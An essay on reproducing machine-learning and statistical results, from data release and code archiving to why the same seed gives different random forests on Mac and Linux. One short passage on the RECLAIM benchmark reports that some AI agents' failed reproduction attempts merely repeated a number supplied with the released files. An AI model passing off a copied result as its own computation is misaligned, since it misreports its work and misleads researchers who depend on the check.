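Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the structure of the real ones. They let an outsider check that the code runs and handles its input correctly, but not that the real data give the reported results. *EHR2Trace* (2026), which describes software for preparing hospital records, built a synthetic dataset four times while changing the order of the input files and the number of parallel processes. Every build produced the same 60 files, byte for byte. Testing the software on real patient records still required MIMIC.

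Owners of confidential data could make a synthetic table more useful by running their own code on it and publishing the scores. An outsider who gets different scores from the same table then knows that the code or environment differs, without seeing any real records.

How long it takes to make synthetic records depends on how realistic they need to be. Filling a table with random values of the right type takes an afternoon. Reproducing the relationships between variables takes far longer, and a very faithful imitation may reveal something about the people in the real data.

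A small sample of real records has similar limits. MIMIC's owners let anyone download the records of 100 patients for testing software. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) used them to test models of chronic kidney disease on unfamiliar data. After filtering, 97 patients remained, only 23 of whom had the disease, and seven variables were missing altogether. The paper warns that the results do not estimate performance in any real clinic.

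### A trusted third party

An owner who cannot release the data may still let a trusted third party, such as a university or an auditor, run the authors' code inside the owner's system and report whether it reproduces the published figures. The third party could, for instance, test the fishing-vessel model on the certified trawlers that the authors had to keep confidential. Everyone else has to trust the third party, so it matters who pays for the work and whether the owner can veto the report.

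The owner also has to provide a computer, staff time and the right software. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, warn that secure systems may lack the programs a model needs, and somebody then has to rewrite them from scratch. The third party is then testing the rewrite, and a different result could be due to either version.

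A rewrite can succeed if the two teams share their main design decisions. In *Real‐world reproducibility study characterizing patients newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma* (2020), separate teams did this and reached almost exactly the same results when they analysed the same restricted database of British patient records with different software. However, the authors worked for the drug company Amgen or for Aetion, which sells one of the software tools, so this was not a disinterested check.

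### Preparing the files

Each of these arrangements works only if the files still produce the same table years later. Authors should save a dated copy of every source, because public databases revise old figures. The Early Warning Project took infant mortality from the World Bank in 2022, but used the United Nations' 2024 population estimates for 2025–26. Its 2022 figures for deaths in battle came partly from an advance copy of another group's dataset, and the team filled in missing population figures by hand, so nobody could rebuild that table from a list of links. If a licence forbids authors from republishing a source, they can at least record its version, the download date and a checksum.

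The saved copy needs permanent storage. GitHub is convenient for work in progress, but owners can change or delete a repository at any time. An archive such as Zenodo keeps each version as it was and gives it a digital object identifier (DOI), a reference that keeps working if the web address changes. Johnson and colleagues archived their code this way, while Watson and colleagues and the Early Warning Project direct readers to GitHub.

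**Selection rules** are best published as code, with the number of cases left after each step, so that anyone who gets a different total can find the step where the samples diverge. *ACES* provides a standard format for writing rules that other researchers can apply to their own hospital's records. Small details in the rules can change the results. In *Illustrating potential effects of alternate control populations on real-world evidence-based statistical analyses*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) studied the link between depression and type 2 diabetes in the insurance claims of more than 75 million people. Minor changes to the blood tests required of the comparison group significantly altered both who was in it and how strong the link appeared.

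The **train/test split** can be recorded in one extra column showing which group each row belongs to. Without it, even the original team may be unable to say how it tested its model, as Amsterdam discovered. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026), which compares eight sepsis models, had a similar problem. When its authors audited their code, they could confirm how they had split the data for the neural networks but not for the other five models.

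A **data dictionary** gives each variable's meaning, unit and source, and explains how the authors transformed it and dealt with missing values. For example, the Early Warning Project takes its variable for political killings from a source that rates countries on a scale where 0 is the worst, meaning that leaders approve systematic killings. In 2022 the project recoded the variable as 1 for the worst category and 0 for everything else, so anyone who used the original column without knowing this would have the scale backwards.

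### Reasons for withholding data

Privacy is the most common reason for withholding data and often a good one, especially for medical records. It justifies restricting access to the rows, but not withholding the selection rules or the data dictionary, which describe no individual. Readers of most MIMIC papers lacked this information.

**Contracts** can prevent release even when the owner wants it. *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms* (2023) describes a model for inflammatory bowel disease that was developed using records of US military veterans, which outsiders cannot access. Another team tested the model on a commercial database, so anyone who wants to check the test has to buy a licence. Such restrictions also hinder journals that re-run results before publishing them. Authors have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract,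 and could ask then for the right to show the data to a journal or an auditor. An authority that buys a model could demand the same right from its supplier.

Publishing names can harm people whom a model has wrongly flagged. In NOAA's case, Watson and colleagues report that most investigations so far have found simple faults, such as a tracking device that was switched off or broken, or an expired permit. Many of these were real violations, but a public list of suspected illegal fishers would have put people with broken devices alongside deliberate offenders. This is a reason not to publish names with the flags. Each owner can still be shown their own record, which is how a mistake is most likely to come to light. The argument is also weaker for governments. The Early Warning Project names countries because it wants others to act, even though, by its own estimates, most high-risk countries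 will not have a new mass killing within two years.

One argument against release is that people who know how a model selects cases will change their behaviour to avoid being selected. This argument is strongest for current thresholds and for variables that are easy to manipulate, and much weaker for training data from past years, which an authority could release after a delay. Watson and colleagues published their variables and cut-offs but kept the enforcement system confidential, so they evidently thought the risk acceptable. Random inspections also help, because they can still catch people who have learned to keep their scores low. Secrecy hides the model's mistakes from people who might correct them, and those under inspection may work out the pattern anyway.

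An owner who cannot release any of the inputs can often still release the outputs. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, a 2024 review, suggests sharing each case's prediction and true label. Outsiders could use such a table, with arbitrary numbers in place of names, to recalculate the accuracy and see how the results change at a different threshold.

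## Releasing the code and the software environment

An outsider who has a model's data still needs the program that turns them into scores. Authors who withhold the program sometimes say that their paper describes it well enough for a competent programmer to reimplement it. Google made this argument in 2020 in a dispute over a breast-cancer screening model.

### Is a written description enough?

In early 2020 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its model detected breast cancer in mammograms better than radiologists in some settings. The team did not release the training code, which it said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". It thought the paper's supplement gave enough detail for others to rebuild the model with ordinary software.

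In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) looked for those details. They checked six training settings for each of the model's three neural networks, such as the learning rate (how much the network changes at each step of training). Of the 16 entries that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The Google team also left out the settings for its random alterations to the training images, which can considerably affect accuracy. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that nobody could independently repeat the training.

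They suggested things Google could release even if it could not package its internal tools. Outsiders could read the code even if they could not run it, and a small artificial dataset would show them how it handled new images. Google could also share the trained model, using known techniques to limit what it reveals about patients. Failing that, it could publish the model's predictions next to the true diagnoses.

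In their reply to Haibe-Kains and colleagues, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues at Google supplied the missing settings in an addendum but declined to release the code. They wrote that most of the work built on open-source software Google had already published. Much of the rest, they said, moved data around and coordinated training on Google's own computers, and was "of scant scientific value". They also refused to release a packaged copy of the model, arguing that regulators commonly class such software as a medical device, that nobody had settled who would be liable for its mistakes, and that the model might leak information about its training data. They added that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

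The addendum, if anything, supports the critics. Half of the checked settings were missing from the original paper, even though the Google team had believed its description was complete and the paper had passed peer review. A program cannot leave out a setting, because it needs a value to run. Google's worries about patients are more serious, but they concern the trained model much more than the training code, and giving a few independent investigators access would address most of them.

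Google does not seem to have released the code since. In November 2024 it opened up models for chest X-rays, skin images and pathology (Healthcare Brew, 2024), but none for mammograms. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system on images from 115,973 women at five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, with a separate threshold for each service. In a live trial at 12 sites, the images went to a system on Google Cloud. Xi and Golden do not announce a release of the code or model. Hospitals learn more about accuracy from tests on new patients than they would from a re-run, but outsiders still cannot check Google's calculations. By contrast, Adam Yala and colleagues made the code of Mirai, which predicts breast-cancer risk from mammograms, freely available, and other researchers have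 used it.

### One algorithm, four packages

Even a full list of settings may not be enough, because two packages can implement the same algorithm differently. Camadini, Bouzid and colleagues tested this in *Randomness control and reproducibility study of random forest algorithm* (2024), using data from the cosmetics company L'Oréal. For each of 4,598 product formulas, they had the percentages of 87 ingredients and a laboratory result that put the formula in one of three classes of eye irritation. They trained random forests on 80 percent of the formulas and predicted the class of the other 920.

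The comparison covered two R packages, randomForest and ranger, and two Python packages, scikit-learn and SKRanger. SKRanger runs the same C++ code as ranger. Each package grew 5,000 trees with its other settings at their defaults. The table shows how many of the 920 formulas each pair of packages classified differently.

| | ranger | randomForest | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKRanger | 19 | 20 | 20 |
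| ranger | – | 1 | 5 |
| randomForest | | – | 6 |

Oddly, ranger and its own Python version gave different results for 19 formulas, while ranger and randomForest, which share no code, differed on only one. Chance probably explains only a few of the 19 differences, since other pairs of packages also drew different random numbers and their results nearly always matched.

To find the cause, Camadini and colleagues removed as much randomness as they could. They grew a single tree from all the training data, let it consider all 87 ingredients at every question, and compared the trees branch by branch. Some randomness remained because, when two ingredients separated the formulas equally well, the package used whichever came first in a random order.

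They also found that SKRanger, by default, does not split a group of fewer than 10 formulas any further, whereas the other packages keep splitting down to 1. The C++ code is the same, but the Python version passes it a different minimum, so a user who left the setting alone would not know about the difference.

The documentation for randomForest was also wrong about the parameter `nodesize`. `nodesize` sets the size of the smallest group that a tree may split, but according to the manual it sets the size of the smallest group that a tree may end with. When Camadini and colleagues set it to 1,000, the tree still ended with smaller groups. Anyone who relied on both manuals to copy a setting from scikit-learn would have got a different model.

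With these settings aligned, full forests from ranger and SKRanger agreed on 897 of the 920 formulas. The 23 disagreements were no fewer than in the earlier run, although the two runs are not strictly comparable. The remaining cause was the voting rule. ranger takes a majority vote of the trees, while SKRanger averages the probabilities that the trees give to each class. If three trees put the probability that a formula is an irritant at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, ranger classes it as a non-irritant by two votes to one, but SKRanger classes it as an irritant because the average is 0.57. Once Camadini and colleagues applied SKRanger's rule to ranger's output, the two packages agreed on all 920 formulas.

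Camadini and colleagues say these differences will not matter to most users of random forests, which is fair if the user wants good average accuracy. In a monitoring model, however, the voting rule changes the score itself. The three trees above give a score of 0.33 by voting and 0.57 by averaging, and Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 falls between them. Nineteen disagreements in 920 is 2 percent. The same rate in the fishing-vessel model would affect about 2,200 vessel-years, though the real number would depend on how many cases lie near the threshold. "A random forest with 5,000 trees" therefore does not adequately describe a monitoring model. Authors should name the package and its version, and write every setting into the code, including the defaults.

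### What a complete release contains

The most useful thing in a code release is a single command that produces every number in the paper from the data. *Failure modes*, an online tutorial on reproducible research, traces this standard to 1992, when the geophysicist Jon Claerbout wanted one command to regenerate a whole dissertation. Without such a command, outsiders have to guess the order of the steps, and a wrong guess may not cause an error. In one of the tutorial's examples, skipping the data-cleaning step changes an average reaction time from about 519 milliseconds to 85, and the program still finishes normally. If the raw data are confidential, the command can start from the earliest table that outsiders are allowed to have.

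The command should not contain file locations that exist only on the author's computer. Such a location usually makes the program stop, but it can also make the program load the wrong file. Svanidze, a student who modelled the early spread of Covid-19 in China, typed in the location of each model's results by hand. *The road to reproducible research* (Svanidze and Python, 2023) gives a simplified version of the resulting error. A model needed a result above 50 to be acceptable. The simple model got 30, but the program was still loading the complex model's file, which contained 70, so Svanidze accepted the wrong model. The error spread to his maps and conclusions before he caught it. He then stored each location with the model's other details, so that he had to change it only once.

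**The trained model file** helps to locate a problem. If the saved model gives the published scores but a retrained one does not, the difference arose during training. The file may open only with the library version that created it. Some modelling functions also store a copy of the training data inside the model, so authors with confidential data need to check the file for it before they publish.

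The settings should be in a file that the program reads, because the settings described in a paper can come to differ from those in the program. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, found seven papers whose released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. When the two differ, the file that produced the results is better evidence than the paper, provided the authors released the right file.

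Authors also need to add **a licence**. Without one, copyright normally bars others from changing the code or passing it on, even if they can read it. The MIT licence, which Mirai uses, allows both as long as the copyright notice stays in place.

An archived copy with a permanent identifier is as important for code as for data. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, followed the links in ten years of papers from a leading software-engineering conference. Links still led to some material for only 17 of the 47 papers from 2015 that had one, compared with 200 of 213 from 2024. Even a working link can lead to the wrong version. In one case they describe, a user who could not run the code suspected that the authors had made changes on their own computers and never uploaded them.

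Finally, a release needs a small test with known output. An outsider who gets the expected scores for 20 artificial vessels knows that the installation works before spending a day on the full model. Svanidze and Python recommend that the test run in about the time it takes to make a cup of tea. A good test for a monitoring model would include a case with missing values and one very close to the threshold, because small differences are most likely to show there.

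### Recording the software environment

Code can stop working, or give different numbers, when the software it depends on changes. Version 4.0 of R, for example, stopped converting columns of text into categories by default, which could affect a model that uses a vessel's type. An earlier version changed how R draws random samples, so the same seed gave a different sample than before.

The simplest protection is a version list, a text file naming the packages the code needs. It works only if every line gives an exact version, because otherwise the installer usually fetches the newest one. Illmer (2025), in *Works on My Machine*, examined 78 papers from a 2024 conference on computational research in the humanities, 33 of which had shared code. Eight of the 33 included a version list, and only four of those lists gave a version for every package. Nineteen recorded nothing beyond the package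 names in the code itself.

A lock file is more thorough. It is generated by a program and records the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need, often with checksums. In R, renv produces a lock file called `renv.lock`. Illmer found lock files in three of the 33 projects. Seven projects specified all their versions, whether in a lock file or another way. Illmer did not run any of the code, so even fewer projects may work.

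Some evidence suggests that recording packages helps code reproduce its original results as well as run without crashing. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, ran thousands of notebooks, files that combine code with its saved output. At least 353 of the 879 notebooks that reproduced their original output came with a file declaring the packages they needed, compared with only one of the 324 that ran but gave different output. The notebooks with different output also tended to use older versions of Python, so age may explain part of the gap.

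A container holds the code, the programming language and its libraries, along with the operating system's files and built-in libraries, which a lock file does not record. It runs in isolation from the rest of the computer. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. In 2025, Muttakin and colleagues used it to run a package from 2015 that needed Ubuntu 12.04, a version of Linux for which they could no longer find a machine.

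A Dockerfile is a recipe for building a Docker container, and an image is the finished container. Each build from a Dockerfile downloads the required software again, so it may fetch newer versions or fail because something has gone offline. Authors should therefore archive the image as well as the Dockerfile. Only one of Illmer's 33 projects provided an image.

Macs run Linux containers inside a small virtual machine, so a container gives a Mac user the same system libraries as a Linux user. It would probably have removed the difference between the Mac and Linux predictions of the fishing-vessel model, if that difference came from the libraries. Other differences remain:

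- A container uses the processor of whatever computer it runs on, and processors can round calculations differently.
- It relies on that computer's graphics card and driver, which matters for neural networks.
- It cannot keep outside services running. If the code downloads a file or sends a request to a website, it fails when the address or the password expires.
- It does not supply a licence for commercial software such as Stata.
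- It does not set seeds, so code that draws new random numbers on each run will still do so.

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, measured how much containers help with old code. They automatically built containers for 443 notebooks from 116 collections. This solved the installation problems in 64 of the 96 collections that had them. Yet only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and 15 matched the original output in full. Many of the rest lacked a module or a data file, and 114 notebooks contained something that changes between runs, such as random numbers or the current time.

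These figures are weak evidence about containers that authors build themselves. Samuel and colleagues had to work out the packages from the code, which often gave names without versions, and they used Python 3.10 for notebooks written for versions as old as 2.7. An author who builds the container while the code still produces the right results avoids these problems.

### How often released code runs

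Several teams have tried to run large collections of published code. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 9,078 R files from the Harvard Dataverse, an archive used mainly by social scientists. They tried each file in three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran in any of them. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, ran a similar test on projects from psychology and the social sciences, building a container for each. Both teams automated the work, but Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on 100 packages, fixing what they could by hand.

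| Study | What the team tried to run | Ran without error | Matched the original results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues | 3,830 R files, leaving out those that ran out of time | 952 (25%) | Not measured overall |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 Python notebooks | 1,203 (8%) | 879 (6%) |
| Saju and colleagues | 460 R scripts | 119 (26%) | Not measured |
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 software-engineering packages | 40 (40%) | 14 (14%) |
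| Samuel and colleagues | 443 Python notebooks, in containers | 59 (13%) | 15 (3%) |

The automated studies probably make the code look worse than it is, because a person can correct a file location in a minute. When Trisovic and colleagues had a program fix the most common faults, the success rate rose from 25 to 40 percent. (They report in their abstract that 56 percent of files still crashed after this cleaning, but their table implies 60 percent. In the table, 56 percent is the success rate for the runs with and without cleaning combined.) But about half of the original files ran out of time, and the team left them out of the percentages. Code that trains a large model is especially likely to run out of time.

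Repairing code by hand has limited success. Muttakin and colleagues got 40 packages fully working, of which only 13 ran without changes. One author, with over 12 years' experience as a developer, could not get another 37 to run. A second author, with over 15 years' experience, retried those 37 and got one to run in part.

Missing software and missing files were common causes of failure. In Samuel and Mietchen's study, more than 70 percent of the notebooks that crashed did so because a software module was missing or would not load, even though the team had installed every declared package. About another 14 percent could not find a file. Among the failed scripts in Saju and colleagues' study, 26 percent lacked a package and 19 percent pointed to a file or folder that did not exist. Of the 264 projects that Saju and colleagues could still retrieve, 261 had no file describing the software needed.

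Newer studies find similar problems in other fields. *Works on My QPU* (2026) found source code for 31 of 127 quantum-computing papers, and about 11 of those programs ran. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists missing copies of Stata, absent data files and file paths beginning with "C:/Users/" among the reasons an AI agent could not run the original code.

Machine-learning papers may now have a different weakness, which is that their code runs but doesn't reproduce their results. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that checks scientific papers, tried to re-run experiments from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had chosen to highlight. Of 167 planned runs, 132 worked, but only 19 gave the number in the paper. Some of the mismatches may be the system's own mistakes, but they are still a reason not to treat running code as proof that a result has been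 reproduced.

AI agents can repair much broken code, which should make re-runs easier, but their work needs checking. Some of the failed attempts in *RECLAIM* had simply repeated a number that came with the released files. In the successful attempts, the agents disclosed any change to the code and showed that it did not affect the calculation in question. People who repair code could usefully do the same.

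Most of these problems are easy to prevent before publication. Trisovic and colleagues found the highest success rates at journals with the strictest rules, including one that checks whether the code produces the reported results before it publishes a paper. They advise every author to test the code in a clean environment before releasing it. Having a colleague run it on a different computer, without the author's help, is a good substitute and will usually reveal a missing package or a private file location within minutes.

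## Random numbers: why the same seed gives different predictions on different systems

The same seed produces the same random numbers only if every computer generates them the same way. Two computers can run the same script on the same data with the same seed and still build different random forests, because some of the random-number code comes with the computer's software rather than with the model. This is very probably why the fishing-vessel model gives slightly different predictions on a Mac.

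### Engines and distribution functions

Programs make random numbers in two stages. First, an engine turns the seed into a long stream of raw integers, often anywhere from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the largest number with 32 binary digits. Then a distribution function converts these integers into the numbers the program needs, such as a whole number from 0 to 100 to pick one vessel from a list of 101, or decimals clustered around zero to simulate measurement errors.

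R's default random-number engine is the Mersenne Twister, which is also popular in C++, the language of many fast machine-learning packages. C++ has an official standard, but several organisations write their own versions of the library it describes. The main versions are Microsoft's, GNU's (the usual choice on Linux) and LLVM's (the usual choice on Macs).

The C++ standard defines the Mersenne Twister completely. With its default seed, the engine must produce 4,123,659,995 as its 10,000th integer, so library writers can check their versions against that number. The standard defines distribution functions much less strictly. A function that draws a whole number from 0 to 100 must make all 101 numbers equally likely, but the standard does not specify the method, so each library has its own.

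*Make Pseudo-random Numbers Portable* (Hořeňovský, 2020), a proposal to the C++ standards committee, shows that the same seed can give different numbers with different libraries. Its short example program starts a Mersenne Twister with the default seed, draws a whole number from 0 to 100 and prints it. The program always prints 53 with Microsoft's library, 82 with GNU's and 92 with LLVM's.

### How one integer becomes 53, 82 or 92

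The engine's first raw integer is 3,499,211,612 whichever library the program uses. Hořeňovský does not print it, but all three results follow from it.

Microsoft's library divides the integer by 101 and keeps the remainder. Since 3,499,211,612 = 101 × 34,645,659 + 53, the program prints 53.

GNU's library divides the engine's range into 101 bins, each 42,524,428 wide and numbered from 0, and returns the number of the bin that contains the integer. Dividing 3,499,211,612 by 42,524,428 gives 82.29, so it returns 82.

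LLVM's library keeps only the last seven binary digits, because seven are enough to write any number up to 127. This gives the remainder after division by 128. Since 3,499,211,612 = 128 × 27,337,590 + 92, the program prints 92.

All three methods are fair, but each has to discard some integers to be fair. The engine's range of more than four billion integers does not divide evenly into 101 parts, so 68 are left over at the top. If Microsoft's or GNU's library draws one of those 68, it discards it and takes the next integer, but this almost never happens. LLVM's library discards every result from 101 to 127, which is 27 of the 128 possible results, or about one in five.

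The second raw integer already causes a rejection, as the table shows.

| Raw integer from the engine | Microsoft | GNU | LLVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,499,211,612 | 53 | 82 | 92 |
| 581,869,302 | 20 | 13 | 118 (rejected) |
| 3,890,346,734 | 50 | 91 | 110 (rejected) |
| 3,586,334,585 | 22 | 84 | 121 (rejected) |
| 545,404,204 | 63 | 12 | 44 |

After using five raw integers, a program with Microsoft's or GNU's library has produced five random numbers, while one with LLVM's has produced two. The libraries convert each raw integer differently, and because the programs have now produced different amounts of random numbers, they also use the same raw integer for different purposes. On average, LLVM's method needs about 1,267 raw integers to produce 1,000 numbers from 0 to 100.

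Two libraries can give different results from the same seed even when they use the same method. Microsoft's and GNU's libraries both draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) using the Marsaglia polar method, which produces two numbers at a time. According to Hořeňovský, they return the two in opposite orders.

### From different draws to different forests

A random forest draws random whole numbers to choose the bootstrap sample for each tree. Each forest in the fishing-vessel model has about 116 training cases, half of them reported vessels and half unlabelled. Suppose a program numbers them from 0 to 115, reported vessels first, and draws a sample with the engine above. The first case in the sample is number 40 with Microsoft's library, 94 with GNU's and 92 with LLVM's. Number 40 is a reported vessel, and the other two are unlabelled. The second case is number 78, 15 or 110, respectively.

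After a few draws, the samples on the two computers have no more in common than samples from two different seeds. Each case has about a 63 percent chance of being in a bootstrap sample, so for each tree, just under half of the cases will be in the sample on only one of the two computers.

The algorithm also draws random numbers to decide which variables it may consider for each question in a tree. If hours at sea is a candidate for the first question on Linux but not on a Mac, the Linux tree might begin with it and the Mac tree with distance from port. Every later question then applies to a different group of vessels.

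The two forests still produce similar scores, because both average many trees grown by the same procedure from the same data. In *Are RandomForestModels deterministic across different TFDF versions*, a forum thread about Google's TensorFlow Decision Forests, a user asked whether upgrading the package could change a forest's predictions. The reply was that they could change slightly, because an upgrade is "equivalent to changing the random seed between two runs". Changing the platform seems to have the same effect, so only vessels with scores near the threshold are likely to be classified differently.

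This also means that the Linux and Mac lists are equally valid, although the paper on the fishing-vessel model reports the Linux results.

### Why Macs differ from Linux and Windows

In the notes to the fishing-vessel code, Joo traces the difference between Macs and the other two systems, Linux and Windows, to the R package ranger. This grouping matches the libraries that R's packages use. The standard Windows version of R and its packages are built with GNU's compiler and use GNU's library, as on Linux. On Macs, R's packages are built with Apple's version of the Clang compiler, which uses LLVM's library. Microsoft's library agreed with neither of these in Hořeňovský's example, but R on Windows does not normally use it.

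The package's code fits this explanation. Wright wrote ranger in C++, and according to his installation notes, it can be built with either GNU's compiler or Clang. The R Project's *ranger 00install*, a log from one of its Linux machines, shows that GNU's compiler built version 0.17.0. In version 0.18.0, Wright's source file *ForestClassification.cpp* loads the C++ library's random-number tools and uses ranger's random-number generator to break the tie when equal numbers of trees vote for two classes.

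Tie-breaking probably did not affect the predictions for fishing vessels, because their model uses scores rather than a vote. The random draws that matter are those that select bootstrap samples and variables. A C++ program would normally make these draws with the library's whole-number function, the one that gives 53, 82 or 92. The most direct test would be to build ranger on a Mac with GNU's library. If the predictions then matched those from Linux, that would show that the library causes the difference.

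Much of the model's randomness comes from outside ranger. Joo and colleagues used one seed to divide the cases into five groups and to choose the unlabelled cases for each forest. If they used R's own functions for this, a Mac and a Linux machine with the same R settings should produce the same choices, because R uses its own random number engine and distribution functions rather than those in the C++ library. Each forest would then start from the same 116 or so cases on both computers, and only the trees would differ. That would help explain why Joo and colleagues found only slight differences, although Joo's notes do not include the number of vessels that change classification.

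An older R package, randomForest, grows its forests using R's own random numbers and gives some evidence that those numbers are the same on every system. In the mailing-list thread *randomForest*, a user ran the package with one seed on several systems. The variable importance scores were identical on Linux, Mac and 64-bit Windows but differed on the 32-bit Windows version of R, where one variable scored 2.25 instead of 2.04. The user suspected the compilers, and the cause may well have been rounding rather than the random numbers.

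### The same problem in other packages

Other users of random forests have run into the same difference without knowing the cause. In *Discrepancy in imputed data results across different operating systems*, a message to the R-help mailing list, Bullinger (2025) reported using the R package mice to fill in missing values with random forests. The results differed between operating systems, although the data, script and seed were the same on all four computers.

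| Computer | R version | Imputed values |
|---|---|---|
| Mac (macOS Big Sur) | 4.2.3 | Set A |
| Mac (macOS Sonoma) | 4.4.1 | Set A |
| Windows 10 | 4.2.3 | Set B |
| Windows 10 | 4.4.1 | Set B |

Each version of R ran on both a Mac and a Windows machine, and the results changed with the operating system but not with the version of R. Duncan Murdoch (2025) replied that an open bug report for the mice package already contained an example that anyone could run.

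Neither of them mentioned ranger, but the mice documentation suggests the connection. Up to version 3.13.10, mice used randomForest to impute values with random forests, and it now uses ranger by default. Bullinger could probably have got matching results by switching back to randomForest, which is still an option.

A difference in imputation may harm a monitoring model more than a later difference would, because it comes earlier. If the authors fill in missing engine powers with mice before they train the model, a Mac and a Linux machine will train it on different data. Publishing the imputed table avoids this, because outsiders then don't need to repeat the imputation.

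Package developers have run into this problem in their tests, which usually check after every change that the code still gives a stored result. *test train* (2025), a test file for an R package that uses ranger, was meant to compare a new forest with one stored from a colleague's Mac. The forests did not match on Windows, even with the same seed. The developer skipped the comparison on Windows, but it then failed on Debian, a version of Linux. The test now checks only that the function finishes without an error.

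Rforestry, another forest package, has tests that run only on Macs. In a log from a Windows machine in March 2025, 448 checks passed and nine tests did not run. The log blames `std::uniform_int_distribution`, the C++ function that draws whole numbers, and adds that the developers had not had time to write tests for other compilers. (It calls the function's randomness "non-deterministic", which is a little misleading. Each library gives the same number every time, but the libraries disagree with each other.)

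Skipping these nine tests is understandable, but they cover such things as predictions, imputation and observation weights. If a future change to Rforestry broke one of these only on Linux or Windows, the tests written to catch it would not run there. An outsider who sees that a package "passes all its tests" should check whether those tests compare any numbers on the outsider's own platform.

### What R, NumPy and Rust promise

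When developers improve a function that draws random numbers from a distribution, users usually get different numbers from their old seeds. The main programming languages differ in how they handle this conflict between improving the function and keeping old results reproducible.

R changed its `sample()` function in version 3.6, released in April 2019. The old method, called "Rounding", multiplied a random decimal by the number of options and rounded down, which made some options in very long lists slightly more likely than others. The new method, "Rejection", generates a number from just enough random binary digits to cover all the options, and tries again if the number is too large. It is fairer, but a script that uses `sample()` to divide vessels into training and test groups will divide them differently from before, even with the same seed.

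Users can still choose the old method, and some do so without realising it. In *set.seed*, an exchange on a mailing list for Mac users of R, Dusa and Dalgaard (2020) worked out why an old and a new MacBook shuffled the first ten letters of the alphabet differently, even though both had the same seed and the same versions of macOS and R (3.6.2). Dalgaard suggested that the old Mac was loading a saved workspace, a file in which R keeps a user's data between sessions, and that this file had restored the old "Rounding" setting. Dusa confirmed this and fixed the problem with `RNGversion("3.6.2")`.

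Both Macs used the Mersenne Twister, so only the distribution function differed. Their records of operating system, R version and seed would have been identical. Authors who use R can prevent this mismatch by setting the engine and the sampling method at the top of the script, and outsiders can start R with `--vanilla` so that it ignores saved workspaces.

NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, has two sets of random-number functions. Its developers have frozen the older set, `RandomState`, so a given seed should keep giving the same numbers in future versions, apart from rounding differences and bug fixes. They do not guarantee this for the newer set, `Generator`, introduced in 2019, because they want to be free to adopt better methods. The underlying engines still produce the same raw output from a given seed, but a new version of NumPy may convert that output into different random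 numbers. Authors who use `Generator` therefore need to record the exact NumPy version as well as the seed.

*Reproducibility*, by the rust-random developers, sets out a policy for the random-number libraries of the programming language Rust that covers both platforms and versions. The same seed should give the same numbers on every platform, and small bug-fix releases should not change them. Larger releases may change them if the developers have a good reason and announce the change. The developers also expect every portable function to have a test that compares its output with stored numbers. Rforestry skips this kind of test on most platforms.

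The policy has exceptions. Rust has a type of whole number that is 32 bits long on some computers and 64 on others, and the developers tell users never to draw random numbers of this type directly if the results have to match. They also warn that draws involving functions such as logarithms may differ between platforms, because not all computers calculate these functions in exactly the same way.

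### The C++ committee's position

Hořeňovský offered the C++ committee three ways to make distribution functions portable.

- **Fix the existing functions.** The standard would prescribe one method for each, and every library would have to use it. Old programs would become portable without any changes, which is why Hořeňovský preferred this option. But it would also change the output of many of those programs, and no library could replace a prescribed method with a faster one.
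- **Add a portable version of each function.** Existing programs would keep their numbers. The drawback is that programmers who used the simpler, older name would still get results that differ between platforms.
- **Add functions named after particular methods**, such as the Marsaglia polar method. Experts could choose the one they wanted, but most programmers would have to learn about the methods first. The standard would still have to settle details such as which of two numbers comes first.

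The committee has adopted none of these. In December 2025, C++ programmers were still asking for a rule requiring every library to give the same numbers, or at least for a small portable set of functions. Others still objected that such a rule would hold back improvements and that people with specialized needs could use a different library.

The 2026 proposal *constexpr (deterministic) random* would let programs draw pseudorandom numbers during compilation, for instance to run tests at that stage. It is not meant to make different systems produce the same numbers. Its author found in tests that GNU's and LLVM's libraries each gave the same numbers during compilation as when the program ran, but that does not make the two libraries agree with each other. At a meeting in Brno, the group that reviews the standard library's wording approved the proposal for a vote by the full committee. Some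 members were worried that no compiler yet had all the mathematical functions it needed, so the author withdrew it to gather evidence that it would work.

The current C++ rules for drawing a sample from a list, reprinted in the proposal, require every possible sample to be equally likely. A note mentions two suitable methods without requiring either. The standard therefore doesn't guarantee that a C++ program will give the same forest on every platform.

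A program that draws random decimals may give different results after a library upgrade, even on the same computer and with the same seed. For example, the Free Software Foundation's *bits/random.h*, a file in GNU's library, contains a new version of the function that turns raw integers into decimals between 0 and 1. A setting lets programmers go back to the old version.

### Remedies

The most thorough solution is for the package to include its own distribution functions. The developers of grf, an R package for generalized random forests, did this after users complained that the same seed gave different results on different machines. According to their notes on MyNixOS's *Generalized Random Forests* page, they copied the relevant functions from LLVM's library into the package and renamed them, so that the package uses these copies whatever library the computer has.

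Another forest package, ppforest2, uses its own function instead. It multiplies the raw integer by the number of options, divides by the size of the engine's range and drops the fraction. For the integer in Hořeňovský's example, this gives 82, the same result as GNU's library. The JPEG XL Project, which develops an image format, also wrote its own random-number code because GNU's and LLVM's libraries gave different results.

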